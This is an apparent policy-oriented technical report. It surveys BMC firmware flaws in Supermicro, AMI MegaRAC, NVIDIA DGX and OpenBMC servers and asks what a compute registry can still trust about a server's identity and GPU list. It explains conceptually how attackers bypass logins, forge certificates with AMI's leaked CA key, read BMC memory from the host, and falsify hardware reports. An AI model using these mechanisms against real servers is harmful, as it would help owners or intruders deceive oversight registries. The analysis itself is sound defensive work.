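| CVE-2026-65220 | Limit a session to the account's own privileges | Administrator rights from an ordinary account | Probably |
| CVE-2026-65221 | Require a signature on a restored configuration | Lasting control of the BMC's operating system | Almost certainly |

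Supermicro's BMCs don't enforce the agreed protection, and their session numbers increase by a fixed amount. Together, these flaws let an attacker who can't see the victim's network traffic guess a session number and send commands with the victim's privileges. According to press coverage of Moore's findings, HPE and older Intel BMCs also fail to enforce the protection. On the other two code bases Moore compared, an attacker has to see the traffic to learn the session number.

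Moore also describes a Supermicro login mode that checks the caller's proof against a constant in the firmware. Anyone with a copy of the firmware can extract such a constant, as they can the password-encryption key described in section 3.

runZero names Supermicro's IPMI software among the affected products and is withholding some technical details until disclosure is complete. Moore's slides do not list fixed versions for the Supermicro flaws, so the January 2026 firmware should not be assumed to fix them.

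### Control of the BMC without altered firmware

CVE-2026-65221 may matter most to a registry, even though Moore rates its severity as medium. An administrator can save a BMC's settings to a file and restore them later. The file is encrypted and encoded in several layers but not signed, and the keys to decrypt it are in the firmware. An altered file can add a program that the BMC runs with full privileges at every start. According to Moore, this worked on about four generations of hardware, and resetting the BMC does not remove the program.

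Supermicro had disclosed an earlier case of this problem, CVE-2023-33413, in December 2023. Configuration files were encrypted with fixed keys that anyone could obtain, so the encryption didn't show who had made a file. An attacker could use the keys to prepare a malicious configuration file and run commands on the BMC.

The attack leaves the signed firmware unchanged, so even a perfect signature check would not detect it. A firmware measurement would probably miss it too, because settings legitimately differ between servers. That makes it hard to publish known good values for them, and NVIDIA's reference measurements leave out values of this kind.

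More directly, an administrator of a Supermicro X11 board can read and write any part of the BMC's memory through IPMI, and so could copy any identity key that the BMC's software loaded there. Moore demonstrated this memory access on X11, but later generations may not all allow it.

Other sources reported two more flaws in 2026. One, CVE-2026-3820, let an administrator run system commands through the BMC's email settings. ZeroPath credits its discovery to the security team at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and counts 23 affected motherboard models. Lutra Security's *Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability* (2026) lists permanent compromise of the BMC among the possible effects. Supermicro released patched firmware in June.

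In July, Supermicro disclosed CVE-2026-3821, a vulnerability with a severity score of 8.8. A logged-in attacker could use it to run code through the BMC's SMASH service, a text interface for management commands, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026*.

### What a remote verifier can still believe

A BMC running altered firmware can report any firmware version, serial number or list of GPUs. Signing those reports helps only if something other than the BMC has checked them.

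By then, an attacker may have copied an identity key stored in the BMC's own flash or memory. If the key is in a separate chip that cannot export it, a correct answer still shows that the chip took part, but not that the signed data is true or that the chip is in the registered server.

Supermicro lists a TPM for the BMC on some products, as well as remote attestation, but the list does not specify what the TPM records. It would need to record the kernel as well as the bootloader. Binarly's X13SEM-F attack altered the kernel but not the bootloader, so a report covering only the bootloader would have been accurate but missed the change, and a DICE key derived only from the bootloader would have stayed the same.

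A separate chip that measured fixed parts of the flash could detect all five of the altered images described above. Those images passed the update check because their own tables determined which bytes were hashed. If the positions were fixed in advance, the altered bootloader or kernel would produce a different hash. NVIDIA's eRoT is a model for this because it reads the BMC's firmware from flash without relying on the BMC.

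The GPUs' own signatures remain valid evidence too, because altered firmware in the host BMC of a Supermicro HGX server does not reveal the keys in the GPUs or in NVIDIA's security chips.

Installing the January 2026 patch does not make a previously altered BMC trustworthy, because the altered firmware could fake the update, as iLOBleed did on HPE servers. To trust such a machine, an inspector would need to rewrite the flash chip, including its stored settings, from outside the BMC, or have an independent chip measure the firmware and settings.

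## AMI MegaRAC and NVIDIA DGX: the first BMC flaw listed as exploited

American Megatrends (AMI) sells its BMC firmware, MegaRAC, to many server makers, including NVIDIA, so one mistake by AMI can affect many brands, whereas a flaw in HPE's or Supermicro's firmware mostly affects one. In June 2025 a MegaRAC flaw became the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The flaw gave strangers administrator access, which a dishonest owner already has, so it matters less to a registry than the fixed keys in early DGX servers and the certificate authority's private key that AMI shipped in its firmware.

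### Who uses MegaRAC

runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists 15 companies whose products have included MegaRAC, among them Asus, Dell EMC, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta. Nobody seems to have a good count of the machines. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware-security software and has studied MegaRAC since 2022, gives two figures in the same report, "millions of devices" and "hundreds of thousands of servers".

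AMI sends each manufacturer a reference version, which the manufacturer adapts and usually gives its own version number. A fix therefore has to pass through every company in the chain. According to a researcher cited in Threatpost's *NVIDIA Patches Critical Bug in High-Performance Servers*, NVIDIA's early DGX servers used a BMC board from Quanta that ran AMI's software, so NVIDIA had to press several vendors for a fix.

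NVIDIA's vulnerability records confirm that the DGX-1, DGX-2 and DGX A100 run AMI's BMC firmware. The DGX H100 very probably does too. In its article on BMC security, NVIDIA uses the DGX H100 as its example, names AMI as the vendor of the firmware it studied, and mentions affected NVIDIA customers, but it never explicitly says that the H100 runs MegaRAC. Some newer NVIDIA systems instead use OpenBMC, which also has flaws.

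A server's brand does not reliably indicate who made its BMC. HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, uses an AMI BMC instead of HPE's iLO. It therefore probably lacks the iLO factory identity that a registry might be designed to rely on.

### Requests that claimed to come from inside the server

Many servers have an internal network link, called the Redfish host interface, that lets software on the host send Redfish commands to the BMC. Some manufacturers don't require a password for this because they assume only the host can use the link.

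That arrangement is safe only if the BMC correctly identifies which requests came over the internal link. MegaRAC did this partly by checking an address in the request itself, so an attacker on the network could include the internal address and skip the login.

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* disclosed the first version of this flaw, CVE-2023-34329, in July 2023, with a severity score of 9.1. AMI had also left a development feature switched on that accepted code through Redfish and ran it with full control of the BMC. Together, the two flaws let someone with no password run any program on the BMC, and Eclypsium scored the combination at 10. AMI fixed both in MegaRAC versions 12.4 and 13.2.

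Eclypsium found these flaws by reading AMI's source code, which criminals had put online after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, one of AMI's customers. The criminals had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, and Eclypsium's researchers got it by guessing its address. Any secret that a firmware company shares with its customers can leak through any one of them, which is a good reason to keep signing keys out of shared code.

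### CVE-2024-54085

The 2023 patch fixed the original flaw, but a similar one appeared. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes how a request could again pass as internal. The BMC's web server and the Redfish service behind it handled the address in the request differently, so an address supplied by the sender could still take precedence. Eclypsium could not determine whether AMI's first fix was incomplete or a later change elsewhere had undone it.

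An attacker could use the flaw to create an administrator account, which gave access to the BMC's web page and all its remote functions. Eclypsium confirmed this for the Cray XD670, testing two firmware versions on physical hardware and the latest version in an emulator. It also confirmed the flaw on emulated Asus firmware and found it in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code. None of these products is a DGX, and whether a particular DGX had the flaw would depend on its MegaRAC version and on whether NVIDIA allowed the host to log in without a password.

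AMI disclosed the flaw on 11 March 2025 and fixed it in versions 12.7 and 13.5. Its severity score is 10.0, the maximum, for a BMC reachable from the internet. Eclypsium calculated a score of 9.6 for a BMC on an internal network, using the older of two scoring systems.

Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed machines through Shodan. Four months later, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 4,110 devices that seemed to run MegaRAC, based on certificates that AMI had probably issued (*July 2 Advisory*, 2025). Neither search could read firmware versions, so neither number shows how many machines were vulnerable.

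Even an owner may struggle to find out whether a server is vulnerable. AMI's version numbers don't match the manufacturers', and they can differ between models from one manufacturer. In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54* (2025), Vlad Babkin, who discovered the flaw, said the only precise test is to try the attack. He expects that manufacturers will never patch some older servers. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists at least nine products from the storage company NetApp as affected. To require a safe MegaRAC version, a registry would need manufacturers' help to build a separate table for every server model.

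The flaw gives a dishonest owner nothing new, but it could help a tenant who rents a whole server. Such a tenant controls the operating system but normally has no BMC account. Eclypsium notes that an attacker can also exploit the flaw from the host, over the internal link, so a tenant could become a BMC administrator without the owner's knowledge. If the server's BMC passes requests to signing chips, the tenant could also request signed reports.

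### What is known about the attacks

CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 June 2025, "based on evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's fix or stop using the product. In an assessment reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), CISA also said that attackers can automate the attack and that it gives them total control of the product.

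CISA did not say who the attackers were, whom they attacked, how many machines they reached or what they did next. A week after the listing, Paul Asadoorian, who hosts Eclypsium's podcast, said the company had no evidence pointing to any group or country. He had asked an AI language model which groups were likely, and its output listed several, most of them linked to China. That list is a guess about who might want such access, not evidence of who carried out the attacks.

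Still, at least one real attack very likely took place. As Asadoorian understands the process, outside parties report attacks to CISA, which verifies them before listing a flaw.

The claim that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue rests partly on a search by Asadoorian and a colleague for terms such as "BMC", "MegaRAC" and "Redfish". They could have missed an entry with an unusual description, but Moore also calls this flaw the first. It was not the first BMC flaw that attackers used, since they had exploited HPE's iLO 4 in 2017 and 2018.

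Babkin offered two explanations for why the first listing took so long. One is that attackers rarely reach BMCs, because careful organisations keep them on separate networks and few, he guessed about 15,000, are on the internet. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659, which weakens this explanation. The other is that earlier attacks went unnoticed. Security software runs on the host and generally can't inspect the BMC, and iLOBleed had been in HPE's firmware for about a year before anyone reported it. A registry should therefore not be much reassured by a lack of reported attacks on a particular BMC.

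### NVIDIA's research on MegaRAC

While Eclypsium was studying MegaRAC's Redfish code, NVIDIA's offensive security team was studying its IPMI code. The team worked from a firmware image, without source code. Alexander Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented 18 bugs at DEF CON in 2023, and NVIDIA's later article on the same work reports nine working exploits. Tereshkin also found several of the Supermicro flaws in section 5.

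Two of the findings helped an attacker with no login. The first weakens the advice in section 3 that an unusual account name protects against IPMI's password leak. MegaRAC compared the received name with the real one from left to right and stopped at the first difference, so it took slightly longer to answer when more of the name was right. An attacker could use this delay to work out the name one character at a time.

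If the name has eight lower-case letters, guessing it whole could take 26⁸ attempts, or about 209 billion, while guessing one letter at a time takes at most 26 × 8 = 208. An attacker would have to repeat each measurement to get a clear timing. Once the attacker has the name, they can obtain the password code and test password guesses offline.

The second needed no username or password. MegaRAC copied part of a login attempt into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length, and the team used this to run its own code on the BMC. The firmware lacked standard defences that make such attacks harder, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory.

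Other flaws required a login but gave administrators much more access than they should have. One function let them query the database of user accounts, and the team used it to recover every password. Another let them read and write any amount of memory anywhere in the BMC's IPMI program. If that program held an identity key in memory, an administrator could copy it. NVIDIA's article does not describe anyone looking for such a key, but a dishonest owner would have all the access needed to look.

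Babkin pointed out that attackers can combine the two teams' findings. An attacker with network access but no credentials could use CVE-2024-54085 to create an administrator account, then use one of NVIDIA's IPMI flaws to run code. That code could get any key that MegaRAC's software can read, but not one inside a separate chip such as NVIDIA's eRoT.

AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers. NVIDIA also assigned its own vulnerability numbers so that its customers could act sooner, so one flaw may appear under two numbers. Babkin suspects that some manufacturers skipped patches because the official descriptions made the flaws sound minor. He said that one flaw described as a way to read a password could also be used to run commands.

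More disclosures are likely. In August 2026 runZero reported new flaws in BMC families including MegaRAC, but it is withholding the details until manufacturers have had time to respond.

### Fixed keys in early DGX servers

NVIDIA's October 2020 bulletin is the most relevant to identity. SCADA StrangeLove, a group of security researchers, had reported nine flaws in the AMI firmware of DGX servers, six of which concern keys, passwords or the random numbers used to generate them. SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors* gives the severity scores, and NVIDIA supplied the official record for each flaw.

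| Flaw | What was wrong with the firmware | DGX systems | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-11483 | It contained fixed login credentials | DGX-1, DGX-2 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2020-11484 | An administrator could obtain the hash of the BMC password | DGX-1 | 8.4 |
| CVE-2020-11487 | It used a fixed 1,024-bit RSA key | DGX-1, DGX-2, DGX A100 | 8.2 |
| CVE-2020-11615 | It used a fixed key for RC4, an old encryption method | DGX-1 | 7.5 |
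| CVE-2020-11488 | It did not validate the public key that checks firmware signatures | DGX-1, DGX-2 | Medium |
| CVE-2020-11616 | Its IPMI software generated weak random numbers | DGX-1 and possibly DGX-2 | Low |

The fixed credentials got the highest score because they could give an outsider access. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-11483* (2020), NVIDIA's record for that flaw, they could also give an attacker higher privileges. The fixed RSA key and the unvalidated public key are worse for a registry.

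RSA is a method for encrypting and signing. NVIDIA's record in the CVE Program, *CVE-2020-11487* (2020), does not explain what the fixed key was for. If it was the web server's key, it had the same weakness as the published keys in section 3. Whatever its purpose, the key could not be used to tell one DGX from another. It was also shorter than the 2,048-bit minimum that US government standards had set for new signatures since 2014.

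This was the only one of the nine flaws that affected the DGX A100, then NVIDIA's newest system. Every firmware version for that server had it, and NVIDIA did not expect to release a fix until the second quarter of 2021. The RC4 key, which INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11615* (2020) lists only for the DGX-1, has the same basic problem.

CVE-2020-11488 affects whether a registry can rely on anything the BMC reports. A firmware signature is only useful if the BMC checks it with the manufacturer's public key. If the BMC accepts another public key, an attacker can make a key pair, alter the firmware, sign it and supply the matching public key, and the signature check will pass. NVIDIA's record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-11488* (2020), lists code execution among the possible results but doesn't describe an attack. SecurityWeek rates the flaw as medium severity. A dishonest owner would probably find it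 more useful than the fixed credentials, because it could let them install firmware that NVIDIA never approved.

The weak random number generation got the lowest score, but it might also deserve more attention. The Open Compute Project advises that each device generate its own identity key, which is secure only if the device can produce numbers nobody else can predict. NVIDIA reported the weakness only in the IPMI software, and the early DGX BMCs had no documented identity key. But if a BMC used a generator like this to make an identity key, someone else might be able to work out the key.

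AMI told SecurityWeek that an outside audit had found the flaws before NVIDIA reported them, and that it had developed patches and sent them to customers, but it did not say when. If AMI sent the patches before NVIDIA's report, DGX owners were waiting for a fix that AMI had already released to its customers.

### From the host BMC to the HMC

In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a different problem on two generations of its newer systems: an administrator of the host BMC could also become an administrator of the HMC, the management controller beside the GPUs. This weakens the suggestion in section 2 that the HMC may be a better source of identity than the host BMC.

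The first case was CVE-2024-0114, in HGX boards with eight Hopper GPUs. The UAE Cyber Security Council circulated NVIDIA's warning in March 2025 and gave firmware version 1.6.0 as the fix. The second was CVE-2025-23337, in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, which NVIDIA disclosed that September in its *Security Bulletin* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists running code and tampering with data among the possible effects. NVIDIA describes the two flaws almost identically, but their severity scores are 8.1 and 6.7, respectively.

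Neither score reflects the problem for a registry. The owner is normally an administrator of the host BMC, and either flaw would give the owner control that NVIDIA meant to withhold. On an unpatched board, the registry could not treat the HMC as independent of the host BMC, so the HMC's list of GPUs would be no more trustworthy than the host BMC's.

As far as the published descriptions show, neither flaw exposes a key in an eRoT or a GPU. An owner who controls the HMC could probably send challenges to those parts and collect genuine answers, but an ordinary login also allows this on some systems. The owner gains the ability to falsify the unsigned information reported alongside the answers, such as temperatures, serial numbers and the list of installed parts.

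### A certificate authority that anyone can run

The AMI certificate authority mentioned in section 3, whose private key is in public firmware, is for Redfish logins. Moore's slides list the leaked key as an already known vulnerability.

When a browser connects to a secure website, normally only the website presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, which this authority supports, the user's computer also presents one, and the BMC can accept it in place of a password. This is usually a good idea because there is no password to guess or to leak through IPMI, and the user's private key never crosses the network.

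The BMC has to decide which certificates to accept. It doesn't keep a copy of each one, but trusts an authority that signs them. If *k* is the authority's private key, a certificate for a user called *name* with public key *p* contains

*s* = Sign(*k*, *name* ‖ *p*)

The BMC checks *s* with the authority's public key, then asks the user's computer to prove that it has the private key matching *p*. Neither step requires *k*, so the BMC does not need to hold it.

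Because AMI put *k* in the firmware, anyone who downloads the firmware can act as the authority. They can create their own key pair, choose a user name and sign a certificate. On a BMC that trusts this authority, both checks pass because the signature is genuine and the forger has the private key that matches the certificate. Changing the administrator's password doesn't prevent this. The owner would have to make the BMC stop trusting the authority or turn off certificate logins.

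The leaked key endangers only BMCs that accept certificates from this authority, and Moore does not report how many do. The authority certifies people and programs that log in to a BMC, not the BMC itself, so someone could use the key to forge a server's identity only if a registry mistakenly accepted the same authority for devices.

Moore also found that four generations of Dell's BMCs use the same client key for initial set-up, but he rates the risk as low. Someone who copies the key can impersonate only the client it represents.

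NVIDIA's device certificates follow the safer design. An eRoT or a GPU contains its own private key and certificates, but no key that can issue certificates for other devices. An attacker who took one eRoT apart and read everything in it could impersonate only that eRoT. Forging identities for new devices would require stealing an issuing key from NVIDIA or one of its factories, which is possible but much harder than downloading a file.

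A registry that logs in to BMCs could also use certificates, which would avoid the problem in section 3 of managing a separate password for every server. The registry would need its own certificate authority, with the private key kept on its premises, and each owner would have to install the matching public certificate. Owners could then read everything in their BMCs without learning how to impersonate the registry on anyone else's.

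## OpenBMC and the ASPEED chips beneath it

OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that NVIDIA and other server makers adapt for their own machines. It usually runs on a processor from ASPEED, a Taiwanese chip company. Two older generations of ASPEED's chips let software on the host read the BMC's entire memory, including any key kept there, unless the firmware blocks this access. ASPEED's newest chip has a protected block for identity keys. A better chip doesn't fix firmware bugs, though. In September 2026, runZero disclosed flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login.

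### Who uses OpenBMC

OpenBMC is a Linux Foundation project made up of many separate programs. One answers IPMI commands from the network, and another, bmcweb, provides the web interface and the Redfish API. The U-Boot bootloader starts the system. Each manufacturer chooses the programs it wants, adds code for its own boards and releases the result under its own version numbers, so two servers that both run OpenBMC can have quite different firmware.

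Moore writes that OpenBMC "appears to be the future" and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies among those building on it. binreaper (2026), a security researcher who audited bmcweb, adds Intel, IBM and HPE, although most HPE servers run iLO.

The evidence for NVIDIA's AI systems varies:

| NVIDIA system | Evidence that it uses OpenBMC |
|---|---|
| DGX B200 | NVIDIA's firmware guide lists two OpenBMC flaws and their fixes |
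| GB200 | Linux's public source code describes a GB200 BMC board with an AST2600, and OpenBMC's has a build for it |
| BlueField-3 network card | NVIDIA describes the card's BMC software as based on OpenBMC |

The DGX B200 entry comes from Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), an article that promotes Eclypsium's products. The entry doesn't specify which of the server's BMCs it describes. In an HGX server from another manufacturer, the host BMC may run different firmware from NVIDIA's controller on the GPU tray, so a registry has to record each controller's firmware separately.

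The chip also matters, because a flaw in an ASPEED processor affects any firmware that runs on it, including Supermicro's and AMI's. A flaw in OpenBMC's code can affect BMCs that use other processors. Dell's iDRAC10 firmware, for instance, appears to be built for a Nuvoton chip, since Moore's team ran it on an emulated Nuvoton board.

### Pantsdown

In January 2019 Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed CVE-2019-6260, better known as Pantsdown. It affects ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips, which connect the host to the BMC through several hardware bridges that pass along the host's read and write requests. The bridges didn't check whether the host was entitled to make those requests.

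Moore lists four routes. The first uses the slow bus that carries ordinary messages between the host and the BMC. The second goes through the BMC's graphics adapter, which the host uses for its screen. The third uses an engine that copies blocks of memory, and the fourth uses a serial port for debugging.

Software with full rights on the host can use them to reach any address in the BMC, including its working memory, its control registers and the controller for its flash chip. It doesn't need a BMC account, open a session or send anything over the management network, so nothing unusual would appear in the BMC's login records.

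If the BMC's software signs with an identity key, the key has to be in working memory at least during signing. Encrypting the key file in flash therefore doesn't help, because the host can wait and copy the decrypted key from memory.

A key inside a separate chip such as NVIDIA's eRoT is safer, because the bridges reach the BMC's memory but not the inside of other chips. The host could still use a bridge to change the program running on the BMC so that it requests signatures from the chip.

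Pantsdown gives a dishonest owner more access than an administrator's login does. It could also let a tenant who rents a whole server, but has no BMC account, copy the BMC's key and keep it after the rental ends. Neither the owner nor the registry would have reason to suspect the copying.

### What firmware can switch off

The bridges are part of the silicon, so no update can remove them. Because they are on by default, the BMC's firmware has to switch each one off every time the BMC starts. An owner who can reinstall an older release that leaves them on regains the access.

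According to the original disclosure, the obvious setting for disabling the first bridge stopped the host from writing to the BMC's memory but not from reading it. To block reads as well, the firmware had to switch off a larger block of functions. An attacker needs only read access to copy a key, so a manufacturer could have applied the apparent fix and still left the key exposed.

Many manufacturers were slow to act. Moore notes that affected chips shipped for years after 2019, and Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* cites the company's article on Quanta servers that were still vulnerable.

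Accessing the host's memory from the BMC is harder on ASPEED chips than on HPE's iLO 4. Moore's slides describe it as possible in principle on the AST2400, AST2500 and AST2600, but the host can be configured to block it, and access is harder on a Supermicro board with the AST2600.

### Secure boot in the AST2600

The AST2400 and AST2500 start whatever firmware is in their flash chip. Anyone who can rewrite the flash can therefore control the BMC, unless a separate security chip checks the firmware first.

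The AST2600 can do its own check. It has a small area of one-time-programmable memory, which works like the fuses in an H100. The manufacturer stores public keys there and turns on secure boot, which then works as follows:

1. When the BMC gets power, code built into the chip reads the first bootloader from flash.
2. That code checks the bootloader's signature with a public key from the one-time-programmable memory, and stops if the check fails.
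3. The bootloader checks the next stage, which should check the one after it, up to the kernel and the file system.

The AST2600 chip enforces only the first secure boot check. Later checks depend on the manufacturer's firmware and can fail, as they did on the Supermicro X13SEM-F (section 5). A data sheet that lists secure boot for the AST2600 therefore does not show how much of the firmware the server checks.

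The AST2600 also provides a way to revoke old signatures, which HPE's iLO 5 could not do. ASPEED's published version of U-Boot includes commands to permanently retire a signing key and to raise the minimum firmware revision that the chip accepts. Other one-time settings can permanently disable debugging interfaces, so protection no longer depends on firmware disabling them at every start. All of these measures are optional, and manufacturers may hesitate to use them because a mistake in one-time-programmable memory can make a board unusable.

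One-time-programmable memory is less useful for keeping an identity key secret, because it prevents anyone from changing a value but doesn't necessarily stop software from reading it. This doesn't matter for the public keys used in secure boot, which don't need to be secret. But if the BMC's software could read an identity key from this memory, an attacker who controlled that software could copy the key as easily as a file in flash. That may be one reason NVIDIA puts the documented keys in separate chips.

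### Caliptra in the AST2700

The AST2700 is better suited to holding a key because it contains Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed through the Open Compute Project. Caliptra is a small processor inside the chip, with its own memory and cryptographic hardware.

Each chip with Caliptra has a secret seed in its fuses. At start-up, Caliptra uses the seed to derive an identity key, then derives further keys that depend on the firmware it loads, as in the DICE method. It keeps private keys in a store that its cryptographic hardware can use but software cannot read. The BMC's main processor can request a signature, but no command exports the key.

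This kind of identity would fall in the strongest grade in section 1, but the manufacturer would still have to certify each chip's key at the factory.

Caliptra does not prevent a key from being misused where it is stored. It measures its own firmware directly, but for the rest of the BMC's software it may rely on fingerprints that earlier start-up code supplies. If that code is faulty or incomplete, Caliptra will sign a misleading report with a genuine key.

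### Two bootloader flaws in the DGX B200

Cyber Security News found two U-Boot flaws, CVE-2024-57256 and CVE-2024-57258, listed in NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B200. They show how a start-up check can fail even when every signature is valid. NVIDIA has released fixed firmware for both.

Each is an error in how U-Boot calculates the memory it needs before reading data from a file system. A maliciously prepared file system can make the result too small, so the data overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker might use this to run code inside the bootloader.

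By that point the hardware has already verified U-Boot's signature, which is still valid because the attacker has changed only the data U-Boot reads. An attacker who can run code in U-Boot could skip the check on the kernel and start an altered one.

The attacker must be able to write to the BMC's storage, which an owner can do but a stranger on the network normally can't. The attack also works only if the server's U-Boot reads a file system of the affected type before checking its contents. NVIDIA's listing doesn't establish that anyone could exploit the flaws on a DGX B200, but a registry should still exclude firmware that predates the fix from its list of acceptable versions.

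### Google's login bypass of 2021

Unlike Pantsdown, which requires access to the host, CVE-2021-39296 required only a network connection. Google's security researchers found it in OpenBMC in 2021. Intruder's *CVE-2021-39296* describes how specially prepared IPMI messages let an attacker skip the login and take full control of OpenBMC 2.9. The vulnerability has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

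The flaw was in OpenBMC's program for IPMI over the network. According to Moore, an attacker could manipulate the session setup to gain administrator rights, and the fix took five code changes. He counts it as the only new flaw in the IPMI login itself published between 2013 and his own study.

The weaknesses from 2013 were in the IPMI standard itself, but here OpenBMC didn't make checks that the standard required. The 2026 flaws are of the same type.

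### The order and contents of login messages

During the five-step IPMI login in section 3, the BMC has to track which step each caller has reached and reject any message that doesn't belong to that step. It also has to check each message's contents, because the sender may be lying.

Moore found several ways in which BMCs from different manufacturers failed to do this:

| What the BMC should do | What some BMCs did | What an attacker gained |
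|---|---|---|
| Apply the same rule when it checks an algorithm and when it stores it | Checked by one rule and stored by another | A session that required no password |
| Accept proof of a password only after the client has named an account | Accepted the proof on its own | A session tied to no real account |
| Fix a session's user and privileges once | Let a later message change them | More privileges |
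| Check the proof against that account's password | Checked it against a constant | A login without the password |
| Enforce the protection agreed at the start | Relied on each message's own label | Commands sent in somebody else's session |

The slides link OpenBMC by name to the fourth row. When OpenBMC's software creates a session, it sets the key to a default value, *k*₀. The BMC should replace *k*₀ with the account's password, *K*, and then compare the client's code with HMAC(*K*, *d*), as in section 3. If the BMC reaches the check without having loaded *K*, it uses HMAC(*k*₀, *d*) instead. The check still runs and calculates correctly, but it tests whether the client knows *k*₀, which is unrelated to any account.

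TechSpot reports that attackers could bypass the login by changing the message order, and that the problem affects OpenBMC and systems that H3C and NVIDIA derived from it. The bypass probably depends on both the order and the contents of the messages. The default value is harmless if the BMC enforces the proper order, because the BMC will have loaded the password before the check.

### What runZero disclosed in September 2026

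On 15 September runZero disclosed the OpenBMC flaws it had held back in August. It described them as critical and said they allowed both a login bypass and privilege escalation.

Moore's August slides list CVE numbers for this type of flaw but don't show which are OpenBMC's. Most come from one block, and section 5 matched several of those to Supermicro. Two others, CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141, cover sessions that an attacker can reassign. They come from a different block, which suggests that another organisation assigned them. They may therefore be OpenBMC's, but this is a guess. The slides also list no fixed versions.

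The BlueField-3 is probably one of the NVIDIA products that inherited the flaws. It is the only NVIDIA product in Moore's chart of how far an attacker can move between levels of control. The card's BMC passes requests to two roots of trust, so an attacker who logged in as administrator could probably collect genuine signed reports about the card. Neither Moore nor TechSpot names the DGX B200 or GB200. Whether those systems are vulnerable would depend on their version of the code and whether they accept IPMI from the network.

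Software on the host has an easier route, because OpenBMC treats IPMI commands that arrive over the internal channel as an administrator's. The channel has no login, so OpenBMC can't determine the sender's rights. Anyone with full rights on the host can therefore create a BMC account or change a password. OpenBMC has a filter that limits the host to a list of approved commands, but manufacturers have to turn it on. Moore says that companies that rent out whole servers disable the channel altogether.

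### Redfish has flaws too

Moore advises owners to turn IPMI off and use only Redfish, which avoids most of the weaknesses he found. A registry would want Redfish anyway, since NVIDIA's switch tray provides signed reports through it. But the program that implements Redfish in OpenBMC has had its own problems.

In February 2026 binreaper found four flaws in bmcweb, OpenBMC's web server. Three let an attacker disrupt the service without logging in. The fourth let an attacker bypass mutual TLS. Section 6 suggested this certificate login for a registry, but it protects a BMC only if the web server checks certificates correctly.

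IBM's bulletins describe three more flaws in its version of OpenBMC:

| Flaw | Access needed | What an attacker could do | Affected IBM firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7254 | Network connection | Disrupt the web service | FW1110.00 to FW1110.11 |
| CVE-2026-7868 | Read-only account | Become an administrator | FW1060.00 to FW1060.71, FW1110.00 to FW1110.20 |
| CVE-2026-18849 | Administrator account | Run code on the BMC | FW1060.00 to FW1060.80 |

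IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-7254 recommended installing FW1110.20 or later. FW1110.20 still had a second flaw, CVE-2026-7868. IBM's bulletin on that flaw lists FW1110.30 as the fix.

The second flaw would give owners a fair reason to refuse to give a registry access. An owner would sensibly offer a read-only account, but if a read-only user can become an administrator, the registry, or anyone who stole the account's password, could take over the server.

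The third flaw is more useful to a dishonest owner, who already has an administrator account. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) places it in the firmware update process and says it can be exploited only under specific conditions. None of the three flaws has been shown to affect NVIDIA's version of OpenBMC.

### Does open code help?

Anyone can read OpenBMC's source code, test it and propose fixes. Google could examine the login code directly, while researchers had to reverse-engineer HPE's and Supermicro's firmware. If a manufacturer published the exact source and build instructions for a release, a registry could also compile it and calculate the correct measurement instead of relying on the manufacturer's list.

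But public code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. In 2021, Google found a serious login flaw in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. That should have drawn attention to the rest of that code, yet runZero found another login bypass five years later. *OpenBMC Security in Practice* also cites CVE-2024-41660, a memory error in a small network service that OpenBMC installs by default, so a manufacturer could ship the service without deciding to include it.

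Open code also helps a dishonest owner. An owner who wants a BMC to report eight GPUs that aren't there can start from working source code, change the part that lists GPUs, and install the result if the board lacks effective secure boot. Doing the same to iLO took skilled researchers months or years of study, but that difference is shrinking now that AI models can read machine code in bulk.

The more serious drawback is uneven patching. Vulnerability databases listed CVE-2021-39296 in September 2021. Vulners' *NCSC-2023-0092* dates IBM's bulletin to 2 December that year. Intel didn't publish its advisory, which Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2021-39296* links to the same flaw, until February 2023. For more than a year, attackers could read the public fix to learn what was wrong with unpatched Intel servers.

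The project's handling of the bmcweb flaws had a similar effect. binreaper reported all four privately on 23 February 2026. Joseph Reynolds of IBM, who answers security reports for OpenBMC, replied the same day that 90 days fit the project's usual timing, but proposed not setting a disclosure date until developers had a fix and manufacturers had had a chance to ask for more time. On 21 April the project added fixes for two of the flaws to its public code, but its advisory covered only one. Anyone watching the code could see the other fix, but manufacturers that relied on advisories could easily have missed it.

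Eclypsium compared how well manufacturers handle such patches. Its sample included OpenBMC's main code and the versions for an Intel and a Dell server. AMI (2025) reports that the study favoured MegaRAC OneTree, AMI's own product based on OpenBMC. AMI has an obvious interest in that ranking, but the comparison is based on the sound premise that knowing a server runs OpenBMC tells you little about which patches it has.

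## Removable BMC boards and signed parts lists

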